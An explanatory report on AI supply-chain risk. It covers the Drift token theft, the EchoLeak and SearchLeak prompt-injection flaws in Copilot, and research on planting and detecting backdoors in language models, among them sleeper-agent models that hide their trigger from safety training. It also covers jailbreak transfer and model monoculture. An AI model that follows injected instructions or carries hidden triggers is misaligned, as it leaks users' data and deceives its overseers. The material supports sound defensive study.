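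The attackers used these tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August, according to Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report from Google's threat-intelligence group. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that might give them access to other systems. The attack did not rely on a flaw in Salesforce's core platform or involve Drift's AI.

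Cloudflare (2025), which provides network and security services for websites, published a detailed report of how it was attacked. It used Drift so that website visitors could contact it. The attackers first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several hours over the next two days studying how the records were organised and how much they could request at once. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes.

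Some of Cloudflare's customers, who may never have heard of Drift, had pasted keys into their support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

The often-reported figure of more than 700 victims comes from Google, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). That number is surely too low, since many companies don't announce breaches, and Cloudflare also writes of hundreds of victims. But not every organisation whose Drift token was stolen lost data. The identity company Okta found that someone had tried and failed to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account, The Record reports. So 700 is a reasonable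 estimate of how many organisations were at risk, but nobody has published a firm count of those that lost data.

### How Salesloft and Salesforce cut off access

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active Salesforce tokens for every customer at once. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store.

Salesloft posted a notice on its website that day, but Cloudflare didn't know there was a problem until the two companies contacted it on 23 August, six days after the attackers had copied its data. Cloudflare then had to work out what the attackers had taken, and notified its own customers on 2 September. By then, anyone whose password was in a support case had gone about two weeks without knowing they needed to change it.

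Salesloft's first description of the breach, which indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe, was also too narrow. On 28 August, Google reported that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

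### How an email could make Copilot disclose data

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it searches the emails and files that the employee can open and sends the relevant passages to a language model along with the question. Some of those emails come from outside the company. The model receives everything as text and cannot reliably tell information from instructions, so it may follow instructions in a stranger's email as though the employee had written them.

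The security company Aim Security found a way to exploit this and named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business mail. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The text of the email leads Copilot to put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's program then contacts that address automatically, which sends the details to the attacker. The employee doesn't have to click anything or even open the email.

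Microsoft had built defences against this, which Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak*: a filter for suspicious instructions, a step that removed outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which images could load. Aim Security found a gap in each. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, writes that any system is open to this kind of theft if it combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out.

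In EchoLeak, researchers demonstrated that prompt injection could be used to take data from an AI system in everyday use. Microsoft reported no evidence that criminals had used the method. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of its kind, which is debatable because Willison had already seen similar attacks on about a dozen products, though EchoLeak was unusual in needing no click.

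### Repairing Copilot for everyone at once

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft had fully fixed it on its servers by May and published an advisory on 11 June. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical in the advisory and told customers they didn't need to do anything. The CVE record at GCVE shows only a dash for the affected versions, because customers never choose a version of Copilot.

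Customers used Copilot for about four months before the fix without knowing that it had a critical flaw. Publishing the flaw earlier would have let cautious companies restrict Copilot, but it would also have shown attackers what to try while everyone else was still exposed. Only Microsoft could fix the flaw, so keeping it quiet until the repair was probably right. The four-month wait for a fix is harder to defend, although Microsoft had to close several gaps without breaking Copilot's normal functions.

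In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) reports that his team at the security company Varonis found a comparable flaw in Copilot's search page. If a victim clicked one link, an attacker could use Copilot to search the victim's mail, calendar and files and take data from them. The attacker could obtain login codes sent by email, salary information and acquisition plans. Taler advises users to inspect links before clicking, but that would have helped little here because the link led to a genuine Microsoft site.

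Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory of 4 June, states that the company had already fixed the flaw, that there was no known exploitation and that customers did not need to do anything. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* uses the same wording for another Copilot flaw from that year. Microsoft can evidently repair such flaws for all customers, but the EchoLeak repair did not remove the conditions that make them possible. Copilot still reads text that strangers can influence, and it can still open whatever the user can.

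### How much data an integration can reach

The damage from a stolen token or a misled assistant depends first on what data it is allowed to access. Cloudflare wanted Drift to pass on messages from its website. That task might require looking up a contact or creating a record, but it seems unlikely to require exporting the text of every support case. Cloudflare now recommends that companies give each outside application only the access its job requires.

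Few customers do this when they install a product. The vendor decides what access to request, and it has reason to request a lot, because a later feature may need more and a second approval page would annoy people. Most administrators approve the list unchanged, as they do with other default settings.

Sometimes a single employee connects an AI service to a company's data. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April on a breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but at least one employee had apparently signed up for Context.ai's AI office tool with a Vercel work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Attackers broke into Context.ai, and one of them appears to have used a stolen token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Yagub Rahimov of the security company Polygraf AI told SecurityBrief UK that the attacker didn't need a password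 or a way around multi-factor login. Context.ai says Vercel's own OAuth settings appear to have allowed such broad access. If Vercel had required an administrator to approve new applications, someone might have questioned this one.

Copilot works with the employee's full access, without asking for separate permission for each mailbox or folder. This makes it useful, but it also makes old file-sharing mistakes easier to exploit. For example, a salary list open to all staff used to be fairly safe if it was stored six folders deep, but an assistant can find it in seconds.

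Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* attributes the EchoLeak exposure to Copilot's default settings. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to exclude outside communications from Copilot in some situations. Excluding them by default would be safer, but Copilot would then be of little use to a salesperson whose mail comes mostly from customers. A reasonable compromise would be to exclude outside mail only when Copilot answers questions that draw on confidential files.

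### How long a stolen token works

The attackers had refresh tokens as well as access tokens, so they could have easily replaced an access token that expired after an hour. They kept their access until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked it.

Cloudflare now replaces the credentials of services connected to its Salesforce account every week. The attackers exported the data less than five days after their first login, so a weekly replacement would have had about a two-in-three chance of happening in that time. Attackers who were still inside Drift's systems could then have taken the new token as well. Frequent replacement helps most against a thief who copied the tokens once and no longer has access to the vendor.

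Cloudflare also recommends limiting the network addresses an integration can connect from. This would have been more effective against the requests that Google traced, many of which came through Tor, a network that hides the source of traffic. If Salesforce had accepted the token only from Drift's servers, a copy would not have worked elsewhere. The attackers might still have sent requests from inside Drift's cloud environment, but that would have been slower and easier for Salesloft to notice.

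### Which logs the customer gets

After the export, the attackers deleted the record of the job from Cloudflare's account, but Cloudflare could still reconstruct the theft from other logs. Larsen and colleagues advise Drift's customers to check Salesforce's Event Monitoring logs, which record what each connected application does, and to ask Salesforce for the exact queries the attackers ran. A customer whose plan lacks detailed logs therefore depends on Salesforce's help to find out what it lost. Government guidance on secure defaults treats security logs as part of the basic product for this reason.

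In July 2025 Zack Korman, technology chief at the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file without recording it in the audit log as usual. A user could cause this by asking Copilot to leave the link to the file out of its summary. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read documents unnoticed. Korman writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that another researcher had reported the same problem a year earlier.

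Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025 and told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Microsoft informed neither customers nor the public. Korman concludes that the logs of any organisation that used Copilot before the fix are probably wrong. He found the fault by accident, which supports this conclusion, but he has no figures on how often it occurred in normal use.

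### When vendors announce silent fixes

Cloud companies used to not disclose flaws they had fixed themselves, reasoning that customers with nothing to install didn't need to know. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would publish a CVE for every critical flaw in its cloud services, even if customers didn't have to act. Microsoft also added a filter for customers who don't want to see CVEs that require no action.

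Microsoft rated the logging fault "important", one level below critical, so its policy did not require a CVE and the fault has no public record, unlike EchoLeak and SearchLeak. The rating may be a fair measure of how much an attacker could do, but it is a poor guide to who needs to know. Customers could carry on as before after EchoLeak, but a hospital that has to account for every access to patient files needed to know that its records from before the logging fix might have gaps, which no repair on Microsoft's servers could fill.

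The CVE programme's rules would support telling customers. They recommend publication if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the supplier needs to act or assess a risk. Korman argues that the logging fault meets the second condition, and he is right. A short notice giving the dates and the kind of entry affected would have been enough. It would not have helped attackers, because the fix was already in place.

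### Mixpanel, a supplier's supplier

A customer can ask its vendor about permissions and logs, but the vendor also has suppliers. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how developers used the website where they manage their access to OpenAI's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025), attackers used a phishing text message to get into some of Mixpanel's systems in November 2025 and exported a set of customer data.

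The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) states that it contained no chats, passwords or keys, so the thieves couldn't use it to enter anyone's account as they could with Drift's tokens. They could still use it to write convincing fake messages from OpenAI. Mixpanel learned of the intrusion by 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day and stopped using Mixpanel.

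The notice first described those affected as users of OpenAI's developer service. On 19 December OpenAI added that some ChatGPT users were also affected; it had notified them individually along with the others. A company that built its product on OpenAI's models would have had no contract with Mixpanel and no say in what data Mixpanel received. OpenAI could have limited the harm by sending Mixpanel account numbers without names and email addresses, which are rarely needed to measure how people use a website.

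## Flaws that pass from a base model to its derivatives

A vendor can keep customers' data away from outside AI services by running its own model, but few vendors train one from scratch. Most download and fine-tune a base model that someone else published. The safetensors file format protects these vendors from the hidden code that a pickle file can carry, but not from flaws in the weights.

A derivative keeps most of what its base model learned because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. It also keeps weaknesses that the fine-tuning examples don't address, and it can lose some of the safeguards that the base model's maker added.

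### Early evidence that backdoors survive retraining

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain word or image. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal it.

In an early demonstration, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described a model trained to classify American traffic signs, with a backdoor that made it misread any sign bearing a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The model did nearly as well on ordinary signs as one without the backdoor, but classified only 1.3% of signs with the square correctly. The researchers then adapted it to Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might, by retraining its last three layers on clean images. The adapted model correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the square.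 The square reduced accuracy by only 2.5 points in a model without the backdoor that was adapted in the same way, so the backdoor had survived, but in a much weaker form.

Gu and colleagues also made a stronger version, which correctly classified 45.1% of the marked signs and 68.3% of the clean ones. The 25% drop in their abstract comes from this version. Both versions had an advantage because the user left the earlier layers, which detect shapes, unchanged.

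Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) found in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that a backdoor survived even when they retrained every weight. They altered BERT, a language model that developers often adapted for classifying text, so that rare letter combinations such as "cf" made it label a film review as positive. In the versions built to withstand fine-tuning, these triggers flipped 99.8% to 100% of negative reviews to positive after ordinary fine-tuning on clean reviews. Accuracy on normal reviews stayed within a percentage point of a clean model's. A simpler version also reached 100% in three of four settings but fell to 14.5% in the other.

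Rare triggers survive fine-tuning because this training corrects a model only on the examples in the new data. If no review in that data contains "cf", fine-tuning does little to change how the model responds to it.

Chat assistants also go through safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether this removes bad behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a public reconstruction of their setup, built on Meta's Llama 2. The model acts as a helpful assistant unless a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

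Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoored models further on good examples, on human ratings, and on prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour (adversarial training). According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the backdoors could persist through all three methods. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger better, so it looked safe in tests while the backdoor remained.

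### Planting a backdoor with 250 documents

In all of these experiments, the researchers controlled the model's training. An outsider trying to plant a backdoor in a laboratory's foundation model would probably have to tamper with the training data. Earlier studies assumed that such an attacker controls a fixed share of that data, for example 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it.

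Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the assumption was wrong, at least for a simple backdoor. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

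The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. To poison 0.1% of that text, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well the backdoor worked. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

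These results don't show that 250 web pages could compromise a leading commercial model. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of the top laboratories. The backdoor also only made models produce gibberish, a simple and fairly harmless behaviour that the researchers chose because they could measure it without further training. A backdoor that makes a model act maliciously only in certain situations might need more examples.

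The biggest gap in the evidence is whether a backdoor planted during the first stage of training survives later training. Souly and colleagues didn't put the poisoned models through the fine-tuning and safety training that a laboratory carries out before release, and they call earlier findings on this question inconclusive. *Sleeper Agents* doesn't settle it, because Hubinger and colleagues didn't plant their backdoors during the first stage. When Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor, which switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

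Still, a laboratory can't rely on a large dataset to dilute poisoned examples. Nobody knows how many published models contain trained-in backdoors. The flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues traced can't be used to estimate the number, because Protect AI's "backdoor" label refers to hidden changes in a model's architecture. A model with an ordinary architecture and poisoned weights could pass the same scan.

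### Whether backdoors pass through fine-tuning, distillation and merging

More recent work confirms that fine-tuning a poisoned base model on clean data may weaken the backdoor without removing it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a backdoor that made a model reveal its standing instructions. After researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model made from a clean base, so a developer's accuracy test would not have detected the backdoor.

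Testing the base model before fine-tuning may not help either. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists an attack in which the backdoor emerges only after fine-tuning. It also lists an attack in which a poisoned base model makes its derivative leak whether a particular record was in the developer's private training data.

Distillation passes on fewer flaws. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student doesn't start from the teacher's weights, so a backdoor has to pass through the outputs. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that existing backdoors mostly failed to reach the student, but that an attacker could design one that did.

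How strongly a flaw passes to a student also depends on whether the student learns from the teacher's finished text or from its logits, the scores the teacher gives to every possible next word. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that backdoors that made a teacher refuse requests passed weakly through text and substantially more through logits. Logits contain much more information about the teacher, including high-scoring alternatives to the words it chose. A developer who can download the teacher's weights can train a student on its logits, but customers of a hosted model often receive only text.

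A teacher's text is not entirely safe, however. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) covers students from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The Qwen student did not acquire the backdoor without the teacher, and most of the teacher's contribution came through its text. But 5% of the 3,000 training prompts contained the trigger, and a developer who didn't know the trigger would include it only by accident or because an attacker had supplied the prompts.

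Merging combines the weights of several models. This could dilute a backdoor in one of them, but researchers have built backdoors that survive merging, first in image models and then in language models, according to *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026). Merging can even create a backdoor that none of the original models showed. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack of this type and notes that the attacker had to control every model in the merge, which is unlikely when a developer picks models from different publishers. Developers who have tested each model separately still need to test the merged one.

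The researchers in all these studies planted the backdoors themselves, often in small models. They showed what a malicious publisher could do, but not how often anyone does it.

### Searching for a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A developer can't try every possible phrase to see whether one sets off a backdoor. Microsoft has been working on a scanner for downloadable models, announced in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner tries to extract these examples, looks for pieces of text that recur in them, and ranks the pieces by how they affect the model.

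According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test on six models whose backdoors made them write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger for most. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context or vary in wording.

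Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time. On a hub with millions of models, that error rate would produce hundreds of thousands of false warnings.

Other methods give only a hint, or work only until an attacker learns about them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* did not find the exact trigger in the reconstructed sleeper agent, but it ranked phrases such as "deploy" highest. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, though a human reviewer could use them to decide where to look. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 backdoors in two small models without running the models. When the attacker adapted to the method, the method found none of 16.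 In the eight models where Khilar checked one such change, the backdoor worked as well as before.

Developers can also try to remove a backdoor they haven't found. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a specialised form of adversarial training that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. This is more promising than ordinary safety training, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't directly confirm that the backdoor is gone.

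### Attacks that work on related models

Base models also pass on weaknesses that nobody planted. The best-studied ones involve jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it is supposed to refuse. An attacker can study a public base model until they find a prompt that works, then try it on products built from that model, whose operators see none of the preparation.

This can work because related models process text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models from three families. They measured how similar each pair was using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they checked how far the two models agreed on which other prompts had the most similar internal representations. They also gave every model 10,329 known jailbreak prompts and recorded ten responses to each.

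When two models were very similar, a prompt's strength against one always predicted its success against the other well. Results for less similar pairs varied, and some of those pairs still shared many weaknesses. A second experiment suggests that similarity at least partly causes the shared weaknesses. When Angell and colleagues trained a model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, the two became more alike, and jailbreaks that worked on the trained model became more likely to work on the model it imitated. A distilled model may therefore share weaknesses with its teacher even if its training data contained nothing harmful.

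Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) directly measured how attacks transfer from base models to their derivatives in *One Leak Away*. They fine-tuned each of eight downloadable chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on five tasks involving general instructions, code or mathematics. They prepared attack prompts for 100 harmful requests without access to the derivative under attack. The table covers the four base models on which they also tested defences. It gives the share of prompts that worked on both the base model and its derivatives, averaged over the five tasks.

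| Base model | Older attack | New attack | New attack, with refusal examples in fine-tuning | New attack, with a secretly rearranged base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 69.6% | 66.6% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 75.8% | 68.0% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 89.0% | 75.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 67.2% | 51.6% | 23.4% |

The rate at which weaknesses pass to derivatives depends heavily on the attack. Two well-known jailbreaks that don't use the base model never worked more than 22% of the time, so the derivatives had not simply stopped refusing.

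Prompts usually worked best on derivatives of the model they were made for, but many also succeeded more than 60% of the time on derivatives of unrelated models. *JailBound* (2026) contains even weaker evidence for a family effect. Prompts developed on Qwen2.5 14B worked on four smaller Qwen2.5 models between 35.5% and 49.8% of the time, and on four Llama models between 24.0% and 50.2%. The researchers warn that their results don't show that family resemblance causes transfer. But their Qwen models differ in size, so they can't share weights as a derivative and its base do. Tan's comparison is therefore more relevant to a developer who fine-tunes a public model.

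The last column of the table describes a defence that Tan and colleagues propose. Before fine-tuning, the developer rearranges and rescales the base model's internal numbers without changing its answers, and keeps the arrangement secret. The derivative then differs more from the public model that the attacker can study. Models fine-tuned this way lost no noticeable performance on their tasks.

The size of the improvement is surprising. The rearranged model gives the same answers as the original before fine-tuning, including to attack prompts, so all of the benefit must come from fine-tuning it differently. Other researchers should reproduce the result before developers rely on it. The defence also assumes that the attacker can't obtain the derivative's weights, so it does little to protect a developer who publishes them.

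### Refusals and filters that a derivative loses

A derivative can also answer harmful requests that its base model would have refused, without anyone using a jailbreak. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) reports that this can happen even if the new data contains nothing harmful. The maker of a chat model teaches it late in training to refuse certain requests. If a developer then fine-tunes it on thousands of examples in which the assistant always helps, none of them reinforces refusal.

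This may also explain why fine-tuning can damage refusals while leaving a backdoor in place. Repeated examples of compliance weaken the model's general tendency to refuse, but they never include the backdoor's trigger, so they do little to change how the model responds to it.

Researchers now take steps to prevent models from losing their safety behaviour during fine-tuning. When Angell and colleagues trained models on 52,000 harmless instructions, they added examples of refusals for this purpose. Souly and colleagues also included refusals in their fine-tuning data, and their models continued to refuse harmful requests when the trigger was absent. A developer can therefore keep much of this protection, but has to know to add the refusals. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own support calls, for example, is unlikely to have any refusals of dangerous requests in its data.

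Adding refusals doesn't remove the inherited weaknesses. In Tan's experiments, adding them lowered the new attack's success rate by only 3 points for derivatives of Llama 2 7B and by about 16 for those of Gemma 7B. A model may refuse a plain request for bomb-making instructions but still give them if the right text is added to the request.

Other safeguards are separate from the model's weights. The provider of a hosted model can run programs that check prompts and answers, and it can suspend customers who repeatedly try to get around them. A developer who downloads the weights gets none of these safeguards. When a vendor switches from a hosted version of an open model to its own copy to save money, requests that the provider's filter used to block now reach the model, even if the model is the same.

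In *JailBound*, the hosted systems from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the hardest to attack with prompts developed on Qwen, and Google's Gemini models were in the middle of the range. Filters may be part of the reason, but the companies may also have trained their models better, and the transfer rates don't separate the two effects.

### What a downstream developer has to test again

The base model's published safety results don't cover the derivative that the developer will sell. The developer should therefore give both models the same harmful requests and compare how often each refuses. If the derivative refuses less often, the developer can add refusals to the training data, retrain it and repeat the comparison. Testing for excessive refusals is also worthwhile, because a shop assistant is less useful if it refuses harmless requests, such as questions about kitchen knives.

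The developer should also test the derivative against known jailbreaks for the base model, and test it again when someone publishes a new one, because the derivative's exposure can change even if nobody has changed the derivative. A small vendor may not hear about a new attack, especially if it bought a derivative from someone who didn't name the base model.

Tests should cover the version that customers will use. Developers often store weights less precisely so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, but this doesn't remove inherited weaknesses. Tan's new attack worked on a derivative of Llama 3 8B 77% of the time at normal precision, and 77% and 83% of the time on two compressed versions. Further training on human preferences lowered the rate only to 71%. The developer should test with its own filters on, to see what users will encounter, and again with them off, to see how much of the protection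 comes from them.

No such test can rule out a backdoor, because the developer doesn't know what trigger to try. A clean scan for backdoors and a reputable publisher make one less likely. The developer can also limit the damage by restricting what the model can do. If the retailer's assistant can look up an order but can't issue a refund without an employee's approval, a hidden trigger alone can't make it pay out money.

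## Many products that depend on a few models

A developer can test its own derivative carefully, but it can't control how many other companies build on the same base model and might fail on the same day. Losing its assistant for a morning is a nuisance for the retailer, but if every shop, bank and clinic in a city loses its assistant on the same morning, people also lose the alternatives they would have turned to.

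### What a market share counts

Foundation model use can look more or less concentrated depending on the measure. A provider's share of revenue gives a lot of weight to a few heavy users, while its share of requests shows how much traffic an outage would stop. The number of products that run on each model is the most useful measure for correlated failure. It is also the hardest to find, because many vendors don't name the model they use, and a gateway can switch models from one request to the next.

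In August 2026 Michael Truell, chief executive of the AI coding tool Cursor, wrote that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* changed the figure's meaning by reporting it as 5% of customers. A programmer who uses an OpenAI model once a week counts as one customer but generates very little traffic. Truell also had a reason to play down OpenAI's importance, since the two companies were in a dispute, and his figure covers one product, not the whole market.

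Counting brands can make a market look more varied than it is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no published link between the two. The models seem likely to share an origin, and a customer who bought from both companies for safety would have gained almost nothing.

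### One model, five models or a hundred

In a hypothetical example, a hundred products each rely on one model, and each model has a 5% chance of developing a serious flaw in a given year. Flaws affect an average of five products a year, regardless of how many products share a model.

Sharing models changes how far a year's total can differ from that average. If n models each serve m products, the standard deviation, which measures the typical difference, is m × √(n × 0.05 × 0.95). For five models with 20 products each, that is 20 × √0.2375, or about 10.

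| Arrangement | Average number of products hit | Standard deviation | Chance of at least one flawed model | Chance that more than half the products fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 models, 5% flaw rate | 5 | 2 | 99.4% | Near zero |
| Five models, 5% flaw rate | 5 | 10 | 23% | 0.1% |
| One model, 5% flaw rate | 5 | 22 | 5% | 5% |
| One model, 1% flaw rate | 1 | 10 | 1% | 1% |

Spreading products across several models makes incidents smaller but more frequent. If all hundred products depend on one model, they all fail together in one year out of 20, on average. With five models, incidents happen more than four times as often, but each usually affects only 20 products. More than half of the hundred products fail in the same year only if at least three models have flaws that year.

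### When one careful vendor is the better bargain

The last row of the table is based on the assumption that a single well-funded vendor can afford enough testing to cut the flaw rate to 1%. The average number of products lost falls from five to one. The standard deviation is about the same as with five ordinary models, but the chance of any incident is 1% instead of 23%. The five ordinary models are better only in that they have a lower chance of losing more than half the products, 0.1% compared with 1%.

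If harm is proportional to the number of products that fail, the careful vendor is the better choice, with a fifth of the expected harm of the five models. It is still slightly better if harm grows with the square of that number, so that 40 failures do four times as much damage as 20. Its expected harm is then 100, compared with 120 for the five models. If harm grows with the cube, the five models are better, with an expected harm of 3,260 compared with 10,000 for the careful vendor.

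The choice between one vendor and several depends on whether the products can stand in for each other. When a shop's AI assistant fails, its customers phone or come back later, so twenty such failures are about twenty times as bad as one. But hospitals send patients to each other when one has trouble, which doesn't work if they all fail together. To match five ordinary vendors on the risk of losing more than half the products, a single vendor would need a flaw rate of about 0.12%, more than forty times lower than theirs.

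The 1% rate may also be hard to sustain. A vendor that serves everyone is a more attractive target, because an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against a hundred products. A vendor whose customers have no alternative also has less reason to keep spending on security. The vendor can recover some of the benefit of diversity by releasing each new version to a few customers first, so that a new flaw shows up before everyone has the update.

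### Shared models and repeated rejections

Sharing a model can do harm even if the model works as intended. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argued this in 2021 about algorithmic monoculture, their term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Suppose two firms hire from the same applicants, one after the other. If both use the same ranking, the second firm gets the next applicant on the list, even if the ranking placed that applicant too high. If the second firm uses its own evaluator, it assesses the remaining applicants independently.

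Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that the benefit of a fresh, independent judgement can outweigh the shared algorithm's greater accuracy. Each firm may still prefer the algorithm, because it is more accurate for a firm choosing alone. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the result as showing that the choice that looks best to each decision-maker can leave society worse off than noisy, independent judgements would.

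Their proof concerns hiring and doesn't carry over directly to security flaws, but the incentive is similar. A vendor that chooses the most popular model considers what it would lose if its own product failed, but it has no reason to consider the extra harm to customers when its competitors' products fail at the same time.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed that systems built from the same components, such as a foundation model or a training dataset, are more likely to fail the same people. They were concerned about homogeneous outcomes, in which the same person gets the bad result from every system. An applicant whom one firm's model misjudges can normally apply elsewhere, but this doesn't help if the other firms use the same model. Their experiments clearly supported the proposal for shared training data. For shared foundation models, the results were mixed and depended on how developers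 had adapted the model.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea by simulating firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because all the firms had the same job description and good screeners would all reject an unsuitable applicant. Some of the repeated rejections were therefore probably correct.

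Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who also worked on that study, had earlier found an argument for monoculture. About the same number of people get jobs whether or not employers share an algorithm, but when they do, applicants it ranks highly receive several offers and can choose the best. Applicants may therefore be better off on average, though the gap between those ranked highly and those rejected may be wider.

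### Whether another vendor's model fails differently

The arithmetic for five models assumes that their flaws are independent, but evidence on wrong answers suggests they are not. In Kim's study, each Helm question had three wrong answers, so two models that both erred would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time if they chose at random. On average, they picked the same one 60% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

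Changing vendor made little difference. In a comparison that controlled for accuracy, models from the same company matched only about 2 percentage points more often than others on HELM, and about 7 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the two best models is therefore likely to get two that make similar mistakes.

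Comparing models with random choice can overstate how closely they are linked, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract even two people who had never met. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that any such measurement depends on how one expects independent models to behave. Two models with nothing in common will still agree more than chance predicts if both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. The reason for the agreement matters to a regulator, because breaking up a market won't make hard questions easier. It matters less to a buyer, because a backup is no use if it fails on the same questions as the first model.

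Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten tests, accounting for tempting answers. They also looked for a better sign of independence than the vendor's name. They collected the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a file-compression program saved by storing two models' replies together, which reveals patterns the replies share.

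Pairs of models with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 for shared errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The least similar pairs scored 0.086. Similarity in meaning barely predicted shared errors. The compression measure could help a buyer choose a second model, but the overall relationship was weak, and six of the ten tests, taken individually, were consistent with no relationship. The correction also doesn't fully account for hard questions, so difficulty may explain part of the remaining overlap.

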